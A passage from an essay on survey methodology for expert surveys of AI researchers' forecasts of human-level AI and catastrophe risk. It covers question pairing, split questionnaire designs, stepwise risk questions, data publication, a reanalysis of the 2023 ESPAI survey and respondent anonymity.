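| Date of HLMI, and preferred pace of progress | 400 | 0.14 |
| General extinction question, and preferred pace | 300 | 0.16 |
| Any question shown to 25%, and any shown to 5% | 35 | 0.46 |
| Two of the 39 tasks that AI might learn to do | 20 | 0.59 |

The released data therefore already include about 800 people whose answers can be used for the official's first question, how many researchers think AI is both near and dangerous. The tasks have the fewest respondents because each person saw only four of the 39. This was a sensible choice, since hardly anyone needs to know how people's forecasts for one task, such as folding laundry, relate to their forecasts for another, such as writing hit songs.

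To avoid confusion, AI Impacts asks each person about dates using either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout, so about 200 of the 400 people who answered on dates and pace used each format. The two formats lead to dates many years apart, and mixing them would add variation that has nothing to do with people's opinions. An analyst should therefore calculate the correlation within each format and then average the two. To learn whether individuals contradict themselves, a designer could show the other format to a few hundred randomly chosen people at the end of the survey, where it can't affect their earlier answers.

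### Sending important pairs to the same people

The easiest improvement is to stop assigning the two questions independently. If one question goes to 25% of respondents and the other to 5%, the designer can choose the 5% at random from the people who get the first question. About 140 people then answer both instead of 35. The average questionnaire stays the same length, and each question still reaches a random sample, so the separate results still represent the respondents. To get 780 answers to a pair, the designer has to send both questions to at least 28% of a sample the size of ESPAI's. If 4% of people skip each question, both have to go to about 850 people, or 31%.

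Planning every pair in this way leads to a split questionnaire design, a name that goes back to a 1995 paper by Raghunathan and Grizzle. Everyone answers a short core of questions. The designer divides the rest into blocks and gives each respondent some of them, chosen so that enough people answer every pair of questions. In a hypothetical survey with 2,400 respondents and four blocks, each person might answer the core and two blocks.

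| Invented: blocks that a respondent gets | Equal plan | Plan that favours A with B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 400 | 800 |
| A and C | 400 | 200 |
| A and D | 400 | 200 |
| B and C | 400 | 200 |
| B and D | 400 | 200 |
| C and D | 400 | 800 |

Each block gets 1,200 respondents under both plans, and no one answers a longer questionnaire. Doubling the number of people who get A with B also doubles the number who get C with D, so the designer should split another important pair of questions between C and D. The remaining pairs of blocks have 200 people each, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2.

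No respondent answers three blocks under either plan. Analysts can fill in the missing answers with a statistical model, but the combinations of A, B and C in the completed file would then depend on an assumption such as conditional independence. A designer who wants to report on three views together should put at least one of them in the core.

ESPAI has one such core question on risk, which asks how good or bad HLMI will be. Every respondent sees it and has to answer it to continue. If AI Impacts also asked everyone for the chance of HLMI by a named year and the preferred pace of progress, more than 2,500 people in a sample like that of 2023 would answer all three. That would justify asking everyone two more questions, and AI Impacts could drop something less important to make room.

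Alternatively, a survey could pay a random group more to complete the whole questionnaire. Grace suggests that paying some people much more than $50 could help estimate non-response bias. Their answers could also show whether associations differ among people who would otherwise not take part. But higher pay and a longer questionnaire might affect participation in opposite directions, so the designer should vary them separately. AI Impacts ran a simpler pilot in 2023, offering $50 to 5% of its addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered payment to everyone.

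### Asking for an overall risk

Suppose the official wants each researcher's overall probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The simplest method is to ask for it directly, which takes one question, requires no multiplication, and covers disasters caused by AI systems that fall short of HLMI. But an answer of 5% could mean that the researcher thinks HLMI is unlikely to arrive, or that it is almost certain to arrive and fairly safe. Some researchers may also forget to allow for the chance that HLMI never arrives.

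Asking in steps separates these views. The respondent first gives the chance of HLMI by 2100, then the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if HLMI arrives by then. If new evidence changes expectations about arrival, an analyst can replace the first probability and keep the second, though only as an approximation, because earlier arrival would leave more time for a catastrophe. The disadvantages are that the survey must ask the same people both questions, errors in the answers multiply, and some respondents may misread the condition. The product of the two published means can also be wrong because it ignores the covariance between the answers. Even multiplying one person's answers leaves out catastrophes that happen without HLMI.

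With both kinds of question, the designer can check each person's answers against each other. If h is the chance of HLMI, c the chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and d the direct answer, a coherent person must have

h × c ≤ d ≤ h × c + (1 − h)

Someone who answers 80% for HLMI and 10% for catastrophe if it arrives (invented numbers) should, when asked directly, put the overall probability of catastrophe between 8% and 28%. The upper limit allows for a catastrophe in every future without HLMI. If she answers 3%, the survey can show her the conflict and let her change any of the three answers. The revised answers may be closer to what she believes on reflection, but only the original ones show how often people contradict themselves, so the designer should keep both.

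This takes three questions, and their order can matter. A respondent who has just estimated the two steps may multiply them and give the product as her direct answer. Her answers would then agree perfectly, but they wouldn't check each other independently. If the direct question comes first, she may choose estimates for the steps that fit her answer to it. The designer should therefore randomise the order, place other questions in between, and compare the two methods using answers to the version each respondent saw first.

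ESPAI comes close to this design, since its question about outcomes assumes that HLMI exists and its extinction questions don't. The extinction questions always come at the end, so the results can't show whether the order matters. A random half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation, before they saw any mention of extinction. As a related test, an analyst could check whether this changed their later answers.

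For most surveys, a good compromise is to ask everyone the direct question and ask a random 850 people the two steps as well, half of them before the direct question. Everyone else would then answer only one question on overall risk. In 2023, answers to ESPAI's general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between the mean direct answers of two groups of 425 would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so an order effect much larger than that would be detectable.

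### What to publish

Readers need the exact wording of each question, along with its instructions and any questions that came before it. After the confusion over LEAP's 23%, the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, as well as its report. The order of questions can also change between waves. AI Impacts notes that it changed some of ESPAI's order and flow for 2023, so a small difference from 2022 may not reflect a change of opinion.

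AI Impacts publishes the full 2023 questionnaire, a diagram of the routes through it, and the number of people who saw and answered each question. Someone who wants to combine results also needs the number who answered both questions in each important pair. The released data should use different codes for questions a person skipped and questions they never saw. Otherwise an analyst may mistake random assignment for non-response.

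For each pair of questions named in the plan, the organisers should publish a cross-tabulation, a table showing how many people gave each combination of answers. One cell and the two totals are enough for a single pair of thresholds, but several thresholds let readers choose their own definition of "near" or "dangerous". Many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, so the table must show which side of a boundary those answers fall on.

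Cross-tabulations can contain mistakes, which is one reason to release the answers behind them. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. But they also report a median of 5% for the same group, which means that at least half gave 5% or less. They report that only 41% of the group gave extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance, although the median was 15%. Exchanging the 71% and the 41% removes both contradictions, so the two numbers were probably swapped, which anyone can check against the released answers. If so, the share giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance was 7 percentage points higher in this group than among people who had thought little about the subject (34%), not 37 points higher.

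The organisers should also publish summaries of quantities calculated for each person. For a two-step question on risk, they would multiply each person's two probabilities and report the median, mean and quartiles of the products, along with the results for each step. Readers can't work out the summaries of the products from the separate medians.

Releasing microdata with the code used to analyse them lets other people calculate results the organisers left out. In December 2024, AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that anyone could analyse the survey's data with new open-source code by Tom Adamczewski. The earlier code was spread over several notebooks, and users had to run parts of them by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski's version includes the source data and automated tests, and users can change settings such as the method of averaging.

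People can use the new code to check published results as well as produce new ones. With the original method, Adamczewski's report gives 2047 as the 50% date for HLMI, the same as the preprint, but 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116. Anyone can examine the code to investigate the difference. The flexible curves come from a proprietary method. The fitted curves are included, so users can reproduce the published analysis, but they need a paid service to fit such curves to new data.

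Adamczewski also used the data to create a single headline date. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found that seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. He therefore combined the answers to both questions with equal weight and, using medians, got a 50% date of 2073. A combined date makes it harder for writers to pick the one that suits them, but it mixes answers from two groups who were asked different questions, so it doesn't estimate when any one person expects both milestones.

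The reanalysis covered only dates, so it doesn't show whether researchers who expect HLMI sooner are also more worried. An analyst could extend it by taking each person's probability of HLMI by 2045 from the fitted curves and comparing it with that person's answer on extinction.

### Protecting respondents' identities

Removing names doesn't make a small expert survey anonymous. Suppose a released file gave each person's gender, region (four options), employment (academia or industry), year of doctorate (ten bands) and citation count (four bands). Women alone could fall into 320 combinations. About a tenth of ESPAI's respondents are women, or roughly 280 people in 2023, so many of them would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague could recognise them.

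Knowing that someone took part also helps an intruder identify that person's answers. Grace and colleagues thank hundreds of participants by name, with their permission, and an intruder could use such a list to confirm that a particular researcher is in the file. Unusual answers can identify people too, especially those who have published their own probability of catastrophe. In a panel such as LEAP, each new wave adds answers that make a person's record more distinctive.

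The usual ways of protecting respondents' identities all remove useful information. Broader categories for region or career stage make people harder to recognise, but they also limit the subgroup comparisons that can narrow the range of possible overlap between answers. Swapping some characteristics between similar respondents makes any match uncertain but weakens real associations in the data. Written comments are the most likely to reveal who wrote them, and organisers can leave them out with little effect on most calculations.

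Hiding small cells in a cross-tabulation does not reliably conceal their values. In a two-by-two table with published totals, anyone can recover a single hidden cell by subtraction, so the organisers must also hide other cells or merge categories. Even then, a reader may be able to work out the missing numbers by combining several tables.

Organisers of most expert surveys would do better to publish a file with answers and few personal characteristics, and let researchers apply for the detailed version if they agree not to identify anyone. Organisers who can't manage access could run other people's code on the detailed file and check the output before releasing it. Respondents should know about these plans before they take part. With a sample as small as Field's, which apparently had only seven safety researchers, the organisers may be able to publish only a few broad cross-tabulations, but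 even one of those can give the official the overlap she needs.
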